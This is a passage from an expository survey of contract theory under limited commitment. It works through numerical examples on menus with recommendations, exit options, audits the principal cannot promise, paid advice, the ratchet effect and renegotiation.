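The third condition requires the principal to be willing to follow the recommendation. It is the usual best-reply condition multiplied by the total probability of the pair, so the posterior no longer appears. Han and Xiong note that the first two conditions would be enough under full commitment.

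The best contract for the pace of work passes this test with two pairs of wage and pace, (5, 5) and (20, 10).

The first and third conditions are linear in the probabilities z, but the second is not, because it applies to a pair whenever a type receives that pair with positive probability. The economist still has to work out which types receive which pairs, so the difficulty that occasional lies caused in Bester and Strausz's programme remains even without messages.

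The test also shows only which allocations are possible, not which one will occur. Adding recommendations to a contract can create new equilibria, for example when a principal that would otherwise have heard nothing receives them. This does not harm a single principal that expects its favourite equilibrium.

### The extended taxation principle

Han and Xiong call a class of contracts canonical if it produces exactly the allocations that arbitrary contracts can produce, whatever the prior and the payoffs. The recoding shows that menus with recommendations produce all of these allocations, and they produce no others because such a menu is itself a contract. The result extends the taxation principle to limited commitment.

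Their theorem for a single principal also shows that no canonical class contains fewer contracts than the class of menus with recommendations, provided there are at least as many types as contractible actions. The proof shows that a canonical class needs a separate contract for each non-empty set L of contractible actions. Suppose any action outside L gives the agent 8 and the principal −8. Within L, each type has one favourite action, which gives both sides 1, while the others give both sides 0. If every action in L is some type's favourite, the principal wants to offer exactly L and let each type take her favourite. If the contract also offered an action outside L, every type would choose it. If it left out an action in L, the types who favour that action could not get it. With a finite number k of contractible actions, a canonical class therefore needs at least 2ᵏ − 1 contracts, which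 is the number of menus with recommendations.

The condition on the number of types ensures there are enough types for every action in L to be some type's favourite. Only the claim about size depends on it. The pace-of-work example has two types and a continuum of possible wages, so it fails the condition. Menus with recommendations still cover every contract in that example, but the theorem does not establish whether a smaller class would suffice.

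Counting contracts is most informative when there are few contractible actions. When the contract can specify any wage in an interval, the class of all menus with recommendations and the larger class that may omit some recommendations are typically both infinite and the same size. The count also doesn't reflect the length of each contract. There are few menus with recommendations partly because each one lists every feasible recommendation, including many that no agent will make. Han and Xiong prove a similar theorem for several principals, though unused recommendations need more care in that case.

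### Infinite types and general payoffs

Unlike Bester and Strausz's 2001 theorem, the extended taxation principle covers a continuum of types, but it doesn't limit how many pairs an equilibrium may use. An economist whose model has only two or three types may therefore still prefer direct mechanisms, which need no more messages than types.

Earlier methods for a continuum of types usually relied on quasilinear payoffs, in which money is added to or subtracted from the value of the other decisions. Krishna and Morgan used such payoffs for their informed adviser, and so did Vasiliki Skreta in a 2006 analysis of a seller who can offer only short-term contracts over a finite number of periods. Quasilinearity often lets an economist eliminate payments from the problem, because the incentive constraints determine how the agent's payoff varies with her type. This does not work when there are no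 payments or when the value of money depends on the other decisions.

Doval and Skreta's canonical mechanisms also cover infinite types and general payoffs, but only when the principal does not see the agent's report. With a menu, the principal sees everything the agent chooses and recommends, so a menu can produce only what the parties could achieve by communicating directly.

### When the agent can refuse the result

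Allowing general payoffs matters when the agent can leave after seeing the discretionary action. Her payoff from a message is then the larger of u(x, y, θ) and the value of leaving, so it is no longer quasilinear even if u is. Exit also changes the principal's incentives, because some types leave if the principal pushes y too far.

Bester and Krähmer (2012), in *Exit Options in Incomplete Contracts with Asymmetric Information*, study a seller who chooses the quality of a good. The buyer can see the quality, but no court can verify it. After signing the contract but before the seller produces the good, the buyer learns how much she values quality. In an example with invented numbers, her type θ is 2 or 4 with equal probability, quality q is worth θq to her, and it costs the seller q²/2. The efficient quality is q = θ, which yields gains from trade of 2 for type 2 and 8 for type 4, or 5 on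 average.

The parties can achieve full efficiency if only one of the two problems is present:

1. If a court could verify quality, the seller could charge its cost plus 5, which is 7 for quality 2 and 13 for quality 4. Each type would choose the efficient quality. The buyer breaks even on average, and the seller receives the entire expected gain.
2. If the buyer's type were public, the contract could set a price of 4 for type 2 and 16 for type 4, and let the buyer refuse the good at no cost. She would be indifferent at the efficient quality and would refuse anything worse, so the seller would supply exactly that quality.

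The second contract fails when only the buyer knows her type. Type 4 could claim to be type 2 and pay 4 for a good worth 8 to her. To keep her honest, the seller would have to cut her price from 16 to 12, which leaves her a gain of 4. She would then accept any quality down to 3, so the seller would supply 3. To make her refuse anything below 4, the contract would have to give her 4 if she refused. But type 2, who gains nothing by reporting truthfully, could then claim to be type 4, refuse the good and collect the 4.

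Bester and Krähmer prove that no contract with deterministic trade can avoid this conflict, even if the parties exchange more messages or make payments to a third party. Each type must be almost indifferent between trading and leaving, or the seller would lower the quality. But if leaving means no trade, it is worth the same to every type. A low type can therefore get almost as much as a high type by imitating her and then leaving, whereas honest reporting requires the high type to get strictly more.

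Making exit random resolves the conflict. In the example, suppose a buyer who reports type 4 and then refuses still receives the good with probability 1/2 and pays 4. At quality 4, a type 4 buyer gets 16 − 12 = 4 if she accepts and 8 − 4 = 4 if she refuses. If the quality falls, her payoff from accepting drops twice as fast as her payoff from refusing, so she refuses. A type 2 buyer who pretends to be type 4 and refuses gets 4 − 4 = 0, so she gains nothing. If the buyer's payment of 4 after a refusal goes to a third party, the seller earns 4 by supplying the quality that type 4 expects and nothing from the sale by lowering it.

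Since nobody refuses in equilibrium, trade always takes place and the lottery serves only as a threat. Bester and Krähmer also construct an efficient mechanism that needs no third party. Both solutions require that courts enforce a random outcome and that the parties not renegotiate after a refusal, even if trade would still benefit both.

### Why one offer is enough

Han and Xiong study exit without these additional instruments. The agent knows her type from the start, sees y, and can then leave, which gives both her and the principal a payoff of zero. Their extended taxation principle still applies because it places no restriction on payoffs. One can replace the agent's payoff with the larger of u and zero, and the principal's payoff with v if the agent stays and zero if she leaves.

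Suppose that the principal always wants a higher y and the agent a lower one, that higher types gain more from staying, and that the principal earns at least as much from higher types as from lower ones. Suppose also that the payoffs satisfy single crossing, so a higher type needs less additional x to accept an increase in y. Then the principal can do no better than to offer a single contractible action and ask the agent nothing.

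The first step is to show that the agents who stay sort by type. Suppose they choose between two pairs, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), with x₂ > x₁ and y₂ > y₁. Single crossing implies that the types who choose the second pair are higher than those who choose the first.

The second step, rent extraction, concerns the lowest type who chooses the second pair and stays. Her payoff must be zero, because if it were positive, the principal could gain by raising y₂ slightly without losing anyone. But the first pair gives some lower type at least zero, so it would give her more than zero, and she would switch to it. The two pairs therefore cannot coexist in equilibrium.

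So all the agents who stay receive the same pair (x, y). If the principal offered only that x, it could choose the same y and keep everyone who strictly prefers to stay, so it would do at least as well. The best offer and the action that follows it solve

max over x and y of ∫ 1{u(x, y, θ) ≥ 0} v(x, y, θ) μ(dθ),

where the indicator 1{·} equals one for types who stay and zero for types who leave. The principal chooses y after x, but both choices maximise the same expression.

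The proof covers equilibria in which each pair chosen by agents who stay has positive probability, a restriction that Han and Xiong call atomicity. This excludes cases in which a continuum of types spreads over a continuum of pairs. The earlier argument still rules out the simplest such case, in which every type chooses her own pair. The principal would know each type exactly and leave her with nothing, so any type could gain by imitating a lower one. The result does not cover more complicated patterns, in which several types share each pair but no pair has positive probability.

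The result also depends on the principal always wanting more y. In the pace-of-work example, a firm that knows it has a type 2 worker chooses a pace of 20, even if she would accept a higher one. Full separation is therefore still an equilibrium in that example when workers can leave after seeing the pace.

### A labour example

The single-offer result makes it easy to solve one of Han and Xiong's labour examples. A firm commits to base pay x and later sets a workload y. Worker types θ are uniformly distributed between 3 and 4. A worker who stays gives the firm a payoff of yθ − x². She stays if y² is at most xθ, as she would if her payoff were xθ − y² from staying and zero from leaving.

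Suppose that the firm wants to keep everyone. It raises the workload until the lowest type is indifferent, so y = √(3x). The average type is 3.5, and the firm's expected payoff is

3.5√(3x) − x².

Setting the derivative equal to zero gives x^(3/2) = 7√3/8, so x ≈ 1.32 and y ≈ 1.99. The firm's expected payoff is about 5.22.

Once the worker has accepted this base pay, the firm could raise the workload. If it raised it by 5 percent, to about 2.09, it would lose the 31 percent of workers whose type is below 3.31. Its expected payoff would fall to about 4.08, so a workload of 1.99 is a best reply.

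The firm could also plan from the start to lose some workers. If t is the lowest type who stays, the best base pay is x = [√t (t + 4)/8]^(2/3), and the firm's expected payoff is proportional to

(4 − t) t^(2/3) (t + 4)^(4/3).

This expression falls throughout the range from 3 to 4, so the best cutoff is 3 and every type stays.

A second offer would not help the firm. A worker of type θ gets a payoff of xθ − y² from base pay x and workload y. Suppose the firm added an offer with base pay of 1.6 to attract workers of types above 3.5 and give them more work. If only those workers took it, the firm would raise their workload to √(3.5 × 1.6), or about 2.37, and type 3.5 would get a payoff of zero. She would get about 0.66 from the original offer, so she would take that instead.

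The firm keeps every worker in this example because the types are close together. The expression for its payoff is largest at a cutoff of about 2.12, which is below the lowest type. If types were instead uniformly distributed between 1 and 4, the firm would offer base pay of about 1.07 and set a workload of about 1.51, and the 37 percent of workers below the cutoff would leave. The firm would earn about 2.17 per worker hired, compared with 1.60 if it chose terms that kept everyone.

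## What discretion costs the principal

The firm in the pace-of-work example earns 40.1 if the contract fixes the pace and 27.5 if the firm keeps control of it. But Han and Xiong describe a class of contracts in which a principal with some discretion can reach exactly the outcomes that full commitment allows. Contracts with audits and contracts for advice fall outside that class, and in both the principal loses something by keeping discretion.

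### Adjusting a baseline

Suppose the contract fixes a baseline x after each message, and the principal later adds a revision y of at most α in either direction. Both sides care only about the final decision, z = x + y. Fines for unsafe workplaces in the United States have roughly this form. An inspector calculates a penalty from the gravity of the violation, then adjusts it within limits for the employer's size, history and good faith.

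Han and Xiong assume that the principal's payoff is strictly concave in z for every type. Under any posterior p, its expected payoff therefore has a single peak, at an ideal decision r(p), and falls on either side. Their Proposition 1 states that the final decisions each type can receive in a continuation equilibrium are the same for every finite α, including α = 0, which is full commitment.

Half of the proof is simple. For any equilibrium with revisions, we can write a new contract that fixes the sum x + y after each message. Every message leads to the same decision as before, so the agent has no reason to change what she sends.

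The other half starts from a contract with full commitment that leads to decision z after some message. Let r be the principal's ideal decision given what it learns from that message. The new contract sets the baseline as follows:

1. If z is below r, the baseline is z − α. The principal can then reach any decision from z − 2α to z. All of these are below its ideal, so it chooses the highest, z.
2. If z is above r, the baseline is z + α. The principal can reach any decision from z to z + 2α, and it chooses the lowest, z.
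3. If z equals r, the baseline is z and the principal leaves it alone.

The principal would often like to move closer to its ideal, but it has already used all its discretion. This holds in every such equilibrium, not just the one in the proof, because a principal with a single-peaked payoff stops short of its ideal only when it reaches the limit of its range. If real contracts work this way, many revisions should be exactly as large as the rules permit.

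### A floor and a ceiling

*Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) studies an uninformed principal who consults an informed agent he cannot pay. Han and Xiong apply their result to this model. The agent's type θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She wants the decision z to equal θ, the principal wants it to equal k + aθ, and each loses the square of the distance between z and their preferred decision.

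Let a = 1/2 and k = 1/4, so the principal wants 1/4 + θ/2. The principal and the agent agree when θ = 1/2. Otherwise, the agent wants a more extreme decision than the principal. With full commitment, the best rule has a floor at 2k/(2 − a) = 1/3 and a ceiling at (2k + a)/(2 − a) = 2/3. Types below 1/3 get 1/3, types above 2/3 get 2/3, and types in between get what they want.

Now suppose the principal can revise the baseline by up to α = 0.1. The table shows how the contract produces the same decisions.

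| Agent's type | Principal's ideal after the message | Intended decision | Baseline | Decisions within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Above 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.57 to 0.77 |

This rule is the principal's optimum, although Han and Xiong call it optimal for the sender, who is the agent. The agent would do best with z = θ for every type, which would leave her with no loss. In Melumad and Shibano's model, the uninformed decision maker commits to the rule. A direct calculation confirms this reading. If the agent may choose anything between t and 1 − t, the principal's expected loss is lowest at t = 1/3, where it is about 0.002. It would be about 0.021 if the agent always got her way or if the principal ignored her and chose 1/2.

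Melumad and Shibano show that when a principal and an informed agent disagree enough, communication helps the principal, who makes the decision, and hurts the agent. This holds whether or not the principal can commit.

### When the baseline cannot follow the message

The proof requires a baseline that can vary freely with the message. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the best rule under full commitment when the agent always wants a decision higher than the principal does by a constant b of up to 1/2. The agent may choose any decision up to 1 − b, and the principal's expected loss is b² − 4b³/3. In the earlier cheap-talk example, b = 0.1, so the ceiling is 0.9 and the loss is about 0.009.

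Suppose the principal can revise by up to 0.5. If the baseline is 0.5 whatever the agent says, the principal can reach every decision between 0 and 1, so the agent's message is cheap talk and the loss is at least 0.031. If the baseline can depend on the message, the loss falls to 0.009, but some baselines lie outside the range from 0 to 1. In state 0.7, the intended decision is 0.8 but the principal wants 0.7, so the contract has to set a baseline of 1.3, which the principal can cut no lower than 0.8. A law that kept baselines between 0 and 1 would rule out this contract.

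The same difficulty arises in insurance, one of Han and Xiong's main examples. When the insurer would like to charge more than $1,000, the contract can hold the premium to $1,000 only by setting a standard premium of $800, which the underwriter then raises by the full 25 percent. But the standard premium depends only on hard facts such as location and type of business, so two shops that share these facts have the same standard premium, even if one owner seems much more careful. Within the 25 percent band, what the owners say about their care is cheap talk. The result applies to insurers only if the standard premium can also depend on what the owners say.

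Concavity matters because it gives the principal's payoff a single peak. A regulator who prefers either a token fine or a very large one to anything in between could never credibly promise a medium fine, because wherever the contract set the baseline, the regulator would prefer some other fine within reach. Concavity for each type carries over to the average across types, but a single peak for each type does not, since an average of single-peaked payoffs can have several peaks.

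The result also fails if either side cares how the total divides into x and y. A firm might promise a base salary and later add a bonus. If the worker's pension depends only on her base salary, she will care whether the same total comes as a high salary with a small bonus or a low salary with a large one, and moving the baseline will change which message she prefers.

### Audits that the principal cannot promise

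A principal can decide whether to audit without revising the contract. In *Auditing Without Commitment*, Khalil (1997) analyses a principal who buys output from an agent who alone knows whether her unit cost is high or low. The contract offers one quantity and payment for each cost. After production, the principal can pay for an audit that reveals the true cost. If the audit shows that a low-cost agent delivered the quantity meant for a high-cost one, she receives only her true cost and pays a fixed penalty.

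The principal has discretion over whether to audit. Khalil (1991) explains in *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts* that a principal who has promised audits will want to skip them. If the promise works, every agent is honest, and each audit wastes money. The best promise is also usually to audit at random, and an agent can hardly check whether the principal is using the promised probability. A regulator with a reputation to protect may find such a promise easier to keep.

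In an example with invented numbers, q units are worth 15q − q²/2 to the principal, and each unit costs the agent 3 or 8, with equal probability. An audit costs 20 and the penalty is 40. A principal who knew the agent's cost would pay exactly that cost, ordering 12 units from a low-cost agent for a profit of 72 and 7 units from a high-cost agent for a profit of 24.5.

Under the best contract with audits, some low-cost agents must cheat. If none did, everyone who delivered the high-cost quantity would be honest, so an audit would find nothing and the principal would never pay for one. Low-cost agents would then cheat, collecting 8 per unit for units that cost them 3. If they all cheated, half of the audits after the high-cost quantity would find cheating, so the principal would always audit and no one would want to cheat. In equilibrium, both sides therefore randomise.

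Let q now be the high-cost quantity, for which the principal pays 8q. A cheater gains 5q if she escapes and loses 40 if the principal catches her. By catching her, the principal recovers the overpayment and the penalty, a total of R = 40 + 5q. Two conditions determine how often each side takes its chances:

1. The agent is indifferent between honesty and cheating, so the probability of an audit is 5q/R.
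2. The principal is indifferent about auditing, so the share of cheaters among those who deliver q is 20/R.

The best quantity for the principal is q = 8, at which R = 80. Out of 600 agents, 300 have high costs, and 100 of the 300 low-cost agents cheat. A quarter of the 400 agents who deliver 8 units are therefore cheaters, so an audit recovers 20 on average, which equals its cost. The principal audits half the time, so a cheater is as likely to gain 40 as to lose 40.

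The principal orders 8 units from the high-cost agent, more than the 7 it would order if it knew the cost. In most models with private costs, including those in which the principal can commit to audits, the high-cost agent produces less than it would if the principal knew the cost. A larger order makes cheating more tempting, but it also increases what an audit recovers, so the principal is willing to audit even when fewer agents cheat. Raising the order from 7 to 8 reduces the share of low-cost agents who cheat from 36 to 33 percent. The profit from an honest high-cost agent falls only from 24.5 to 24, because profit is highest at 7 and changes little near that quantity.

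| | Units from a high-cost agent | Probability of an audit after the high-cost quantity | Low-cost agents who cheat | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal knows the cost | 7 | 0 | 0 | 48.3 |
| Principal commits to audits | 6.2 | 0.44 | 0 | 43.7 |
| Principal chooses whether to audit | 8 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 40 |
| No audits | 2 | 0 | 0 | 37 |

Discretion over the audit costs the principal 3.7 in this example. None of that goes to the agent, whose expected payoff is zero in the first three rows. Khalil proves that this pattern holds generally in the two-cost model when the principal uses audits: the agent earns no rent, the high-cost quantity exceeds its full-information level, and the principal audits more often than under commitment. Khalil compares the principal to two people, one who writes the contract and one who decides whether to audit. The contract writer can deter cheating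 only by giving the auditor a reason to audit.

Khalil also notes that if the principal had to pay before any audit, the terms of the contract would no longer affect how often agents cheat, and both quantities would return to their full-information levels. This supports the explanation that the principal raises output to make audits worthwhile. A heavier penalty also makes audits worthwhile, at less cost to the principal. If the penalty in the example were 400, fewer than 5 percent of low-cost agents would cheat, and the principal would earn about 47.1. Khalil takes the penalty as given because laws often limit it. The model also assumes that audits are always accurate and that there are only two cost levels. Khalil warns that with more levels there may be no unique equilibrium.

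Similar distortions appear in other contracts. *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment* considers an insurer that cannot promise to investigate claims. Policyholders sometimes misreport their losses, and the best policy pays more than the full loss when the loss is large. In *Project Financing when the Principal Cannot Commit*, the financier cannot promise to audit, and the entrepreneur raises more money than the project needs.

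### Paying for advice

In Krishna and Morgan's model, the principal can commit to payments that depend on the adviser's message but keeps control of the decision. They fully solve the case that adds these payments to the earlier cheap-talk example, in which the principal wants the decision to equal the state θ and the adviser wants it to equal θ + b.

Suppose the principal believes every report m and pays t(m) = 2b(1 − m) for it. In state θ, the adviser's payoff is

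2b(1 − m) − (m − θ − b)² = −(m − θ)² + 2b(1 − θ) − b².

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is largest when m = θ, so the adviser tells the truth. The principal doesn't need to commit to a decision, because it wants to follow an honest report anyway. Full revelation is therefore feasible for any bias.

But the average payment is b. If b = 0.1, the principal pays 0.1 on average, whereas it would lose only 0.083 by ignoring the adviser. Krishna and Morgan find that in this case, with a uniform state and quadratic losses, paying for full revelation is always worse than having no contract.

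As in the general model, the principal gains by letting the adviser be vague about the highest states, because this lowers the payments for all the others. Suppose the adviser may say only "above 0.9" for the highest states and receives nothing for it. With b = 0.1, the principal loses less than 0.0001 on average from this vagueness but pays 0.0125 less in every state below 0.9.

Under the best contract for b = 0.1, the adviser reports the state exactly if it is below 0.2, says "low" if it is between 0.2 and 0.4, and says "high" if it is above 0.4. The principal chooses 0.3 after "low" and 0.7 after "high". The payment to the adviser falls steadily from 0.05 for a report of 0 to 0.01 for a report of 0.2, and is zero for "low" or "high". The principal's expected loss, including the payments, is about 0.025, compared with 0.031 when the adviser is unpaid.

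Without a contract, the adviser says "high" for every state above 0.3, and the principal would like her to say "low" more often. To move the cutoff to 0.4 by paying for the message "low", the principal would have to pay 0.05 each time, at an expected cost of 0.02, for better information worth only 0.0075. The best contract moves the cutoff to 0.4 by paying for exact reports of states below 0.2, and its expected payments are only 0.006. "Low" then refers only to states between 0.2 and 0.4, so the principal responds with a higher decision. The adviser prefers that decision, which makes her more willing to say "low" without being paid.

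Krishna and Morgan prove that, in the uniform-quadratic case, the principal should never pay for imprecise advice. They fix the principal's expected spending and show that, whatever the amount, it is best spent entirely on exact reports of the lowest states. They also show that the principal never pays for more than a quarter of the states.

The table gives the principal's expected loss, including payments, calculated from their solution. Under full commitment, the contract fixes both the payment and the decision.

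| Adviser's bias b | No contract | Payments only | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.039 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Krishna and Morgan conclude in the published version of their paper that paying for advice helps most when the adviser's bias is moderate. An adviser with a small bias reveals a good deal for free, and one with a large bias charges too much to reveal the truth. In this case the gain is greatest at b = 1/4, where an unpaid adviser stops conveying any information. From b = 1/2 onwards, payments without commitment to a decision are useless.

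For most biases, a principal gains more from being able to commit to a decision than from being able to pay the adviser. Krishna and Morgan find that when the bias b is below 1/2, a principal who pays nothing but lets the adviser choose any decision up to 1 − b does better than one who pays and keeps control of the decision. If b is below about 0.244, even letting the adviser choose without a ceiling is better than paying and keeping control. But both arrangements require the principal not to overrule the adviser afterwards, which a principal with limited commitment cannot promise.

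### Limits in the right place

Han and Xiong explain the difference between these cases by whether the discretionary action revises the contractible one or is a separate instrument, as an audit is. The pace-of-work example suggests a slightly broader test. Wage and pace are separate instruments, but suppose a court could enforce a maximum pace for each message, though not an exact pace. Once the firm knows the worker's type, it prefers paces of 5 and 20. If the maximums were 4.05 and 12, the best paces under full commitment, the firm would choose the maximum each time and earn the full 40.1.

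In these examples, the principal loses nothing from having discretion when the contract can limit its choices so that the intended action is the best one left. A movable baseline does this automatically. A payment schedule for advice leaves every decision open, so the principal always acts on its beliefs, and the contract can change the decision only by changing what the principal learns. A worker's right to quit after seeing the pace also restrains the firm, but only to a pace the worker will tolerate.

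Preferences can also make discretion harmless, even without such limits. Vohra, Espinosa and Ray (2021), in *A Principal-Agent Relationship with No Advantage to Commitment*, assume that the principal's payoff depends only on the agent's type and how well off she is, so the principal is indifferent between two outcomes whenever the agent is. They also assume that the best contract can be reduced to a smaller menu in which each type is as well off as before and strictly prefers her own item, and that whenever the principal can improve on an action, it can do so with a small change.

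Under these conditions, the principal gains nothing from commitment. Suppose that after hearing a message, the principal wanted to depart from the action it had promised. It could have promised an action slightly closer to the one it now prefers. Since each type strictly prefers her own item, a small enough change would not lead any type to switch, so the original contract was not optimal.

The pace-of-work example violates the main assumption. A type 1 worker gets a payoff of zero from either a wage of 5 at a pace of 5 or a wage of 20 at a pace of 10, but the firm earns 20 from her in the first case and loses 20 in the second.

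Vohra and colleagues give a hiring example in which commitment also has value. A firm wants to hire specialists and would rather not hire generalists, but a generalist harms it less in a general job than in a specialist one. If the firm can commit, it promises generalists the general job, which they prefer, so they identify themselves. Without commitment, it would turn away anyone who admitted to being a generalist, so everyone claims to be a specialist and gets the specialist job. Suppose the two types are equally likely, and the firm's payoff is 2 from hiring a specialist, −1 from a generalist in the specialist job, and −1/2 from a generalist in the general job. Its expected payoff is 0.75 with commitment and 0.5 without it.

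## When the later decision is the next contract

A discretionary action can itself be a contract. A landlord who signs a one-year lease will choose next year's rent after seeing how the tenant responded to this year's, and a tenant who accepts a high rent too readily may face a higher one next year.

This fits the definition of continuation equilibrium without any change. In a relationship of two periods, x is the contract for the first and y is the contract that the principal offers for the second. If both sides discount the second period by a factor δ, their payoffs are

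u(x, y, θ) = u₁(x, θ) + δU₂(y, θ) and v(x, y, θ) = v₁(x, θ) + δV₂(y, θ),

where U₂ and V₂ are what each side gets from y when the agent responds to it in her own interest. The best-reply condition then requires the second contract to be optimal for the principal's posterior. Beccuti and Möller (2021), in *Screening by mode of trade*, read a two-period problem this way. They treat the second price as the discretionary action and apply Bester and Strausz's 2001 theorem, so a menu of two contracts is enough for two types.

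With more periods, U₂ and V₂ become the values of a continuation game that starts from the updated belief. If there is a last period, one can work backwards from it. The last contract solves a full-commitment problem for each possible belief, which gives the values needed for the contract before it.

### Renting a machine twice

Suppose a seller rents a machine to the same buyer in each of two years. A year's use is worth 2 to a high type and 1 to a low type, and the buyer is a high type with probability 0.8. The machine costs nothing to supply and nobody discounts the future. With full commitment, the seller charges 2 in both years, rents only to the high type and earns 2 × 0.8 × 2 = 3.2.

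Without commitment, the second price must be optimal given the seller's belief. If the buyer is a high type with posterior probability p, a price of 2 earns 2p in expectation and a price of 1 earns 1. The seller therefore charges 2 when p is above 1/2 and 1 when it is below, and is indifferent at 1/2.

The commitment outcome now fails. If every high type rented at 2 in the first year, only low types would refuse, and the seller would offer the machine to them at 1 in the second. A high type could then refuse, wait a year and gain 1. But there is a continuation equilibrium in which high types accept the first price of 2 with probability 3/4 and low types refuse it:

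1. Beliefs follow Bayes' rule. Out of 100 buyers, 60 high types rent, while 20 high types and 20 low types refuse. The posterior is 1 after acceptance and 1/2 after refusal.
2. The second price is a best reply. The seller charges 2 after acceptance. After refusal, both prices earn 1 on average, so charging 2 is optimal.
3. A high type is willing to mix, because she gets zero whether she rents now or refuses.
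4. A low type prefers to refuse, because renting at 2 would cost her 1 and bring her nothing later.

The 60 buyers who rent pay 2 twice, and the other 20 high types pay 2 once, so the seller earns 280 from 100 buyers, or 2.8 per buyer.

A first price of 1 leads to at least two other equilibria. In the pooling equilibrium, everyone rents, the seller's belief stays at 0.8 and the second price is 2. A high type gains 1 in the first year and could gain at most 1 by refusing, whatever the seller then believed. A low type gets zero either way. In the separating equilibrium, only high types rent, and the seller then charges 2 to those who rented and 1 to those who refused. A high type gains 1 in the first year by renting or 1 in the second by refusing, and a low type is again indifferent.

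| First price and response | Revenue, year 1 | Revenue, year 2 | Total | High type's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, full commitment | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 2, high types accept with probability 3/4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 1, everyone accepts | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 1, only high types accept | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1 |

The seller's payoff of 2.8 depends on a favourable equilibrium. At a first price of exactly 2, high types could also accept less often, since the seller would still charge 2 after a refusal. If they never accepted, the seller would earn only 1.6. In this example, the seller can avoid the problem by cutting the first price slightly. At 1.9, high types must accept with probability exactly 3/4. If they accepted less often, the seller would charge 2 after a refusal, and each high type would rather rent now. If they accepted more often, the seller would charge 1 after a refusal,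 and each would rather wait. After a refusal, the seller charges 1 with probability 0.1, which keeps high types indifferent, and earns 2.74 overall.

Beccuti and Möller derive the general condition for this kind of partial separation. With values of 1 and 2 and no discounting, such separation is best when the probability of a high type is at least 3/4. They leave open whether a device that garbles the buyer's choice could help a seller who rents, but in this example it could not. The method that gave 28.70 for the pace of work gives 2.8 here.

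### The ratchet effect

A buyer who rents at 2 reveals that she can afford to pay 2 again. More generally, an agent who performs well today faces more demanding terms tomorrow, so she holds back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A colleague told Laffont and Tirole about garment workers at Levi's who hid finished goods to avoid looking too productive.

*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983; journal version 1985) studies a central planner who pays a firm a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of output. The firm has high or low productivity, and the planner sets new terms in the second period. A highly productive firm that wants to look unproductive has to produce as little as an unproductive one, so it loses some of its first-period bonus. If this loss is small compared with the rent it would earn later, both types produce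 the same amount. If the loss is large, they produce different amounts, and in between the productive firm randomizes between the two. As long as both types produce, each bonus leads to only one continuation equilibrium.

Suppose, in an invented example, that productivity θ is 1 or 2, output y costs the firm y²/(2θ), and each unit is worth 10 to the planner after allowing for the cost of raising money. At a bonus of 10 per unit, the unproductive firm makes 10 units and the productive one makes 20. The productive firm would lose 25 in profit by making only 10. But if that led the planner to believe it was unproductive, the next contract would offer the same bonus with a fixed charge of 50, which would leave an unproductive firm with nothing and a productive one with 50. A productive firm that values the two periods equally therefore hides its productivity.

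The planner can make hiding more expensive by raising the bonus. At a bonus of b, hiding costs b²/4, so the types separate fully only if b is at least 14.1. At that bonus, the firm produces too much, because a unit is worth only 10. Freixas and colleagues prove that when hiding costs more at a higher bonus, as it does here, the best first bonus is at least as high as in a one-period relationship. The planner may still find full separation too expensive.

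### Taking the money and leaving

An offer generous enough to make a high type reveal herself can also attract low types. Suppose the rental example lasts three years instead of two. A high type who passes for a low type in the first year can rent at 1 in each of the next two, for a total gain of 2. To persuade her to reveal herself, the seller would have to let her use the machine free in the first year. A low type would then accept too, get a year's use worth 1, and decline to rent at 2 afterwards.

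A more elaborate menu cannot avoid this. Suppose that in the first year a high type gets the machine with probability x_H and a low type with probability x_L, at any prices. A high type must not gain by imitating a low one, and a low type must not gain by imitating a high one and then leaving. If we add these two constraints, the prices cancel and leave

(2 − 1)(x_H − x_L) ≥ the high type's later gain from passing for a low type.

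With two years, the later gain is 1, so separation is just possible if a low type gets nothing in the first year. With three years, the gain is 2, and no menu can separate the types at the start.

Laffont and Tirole's proof that a regulator can never fully separate a continuum of firms relies on the same conflict. Each firm has an inefficiency parameter β and reduces its cost below β by making an effort. Suppose the first-period scheme separated all the firms, and let g be the rate at which a firm's first-period profit would change if it imitated a slightly less efficient one. There are two ways to deviate:

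1. The firm can imitate its less efficient neighbour. The regulator then sets it an easy target in the second period, which is worth δ for each unit of difference in β. The firm refrains only if g + δ ≤ 0.
2. The firm can imitate its more efficient neighbour and quit before the regulator sets a target it cannot profitably meet. It refrains only if −g ≤ 0.

The two conditions cannot both hold when δ is positive. A reward that stops an efficient firm from hiding its efficiency always attracts a slightly less efficient firm, which takes the money and leaves.

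With finitely many types of firm, separation may be possible, but only if their costs are far enough apart. When effort e costs the firm αe²/2 and firms sort into intervals, Laffont and Tirole find that the cost levels must differ by at least δ/α. With more types, full separation requires a wider range of costs and distorts effort more.

If the regulator is only slightly unsure of the firm's efficiency, its best simple scheme is to set one cost target for everyone. The least efficient firms then work harder than a fully informed regulator would want, which limits how much the efficient ones can slack. Laffont and Tirole could not prove that this target beats every more complicated arrangement. They conclude that, without commitment, agents can get only "low-powered" incentives, where pay responds weakly to performance. The planner's higher bonus suggests the opposite, but that model has only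 two types and linear rewards.

### Long-term contracts that the parties can rewrite

The seller and the regulator sign contracts for one period at a time. Many other parties can sign longer contracts but cannot commit not to renegotiate them. The discretionary action y is then an offer to replace the old contract, and the agent can refuse it and keep the old terms. Her right to refuse protects her from a principal who wants to use what it has learned against her, but it does not prevent changes that both sides want.

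Such changes can still undo the original incentives. *Contract renegotiation in models of asymmetric information* describes an insurer and a firm whose contract sets second-period employment inefficiently low to deter the firm from misreporting its circumstances. Once the firm's first-period employment reveals those circumstances, both sides gain by restoring efficient employment. But if the firm foresees this change, it no longer has a reason to be honest.

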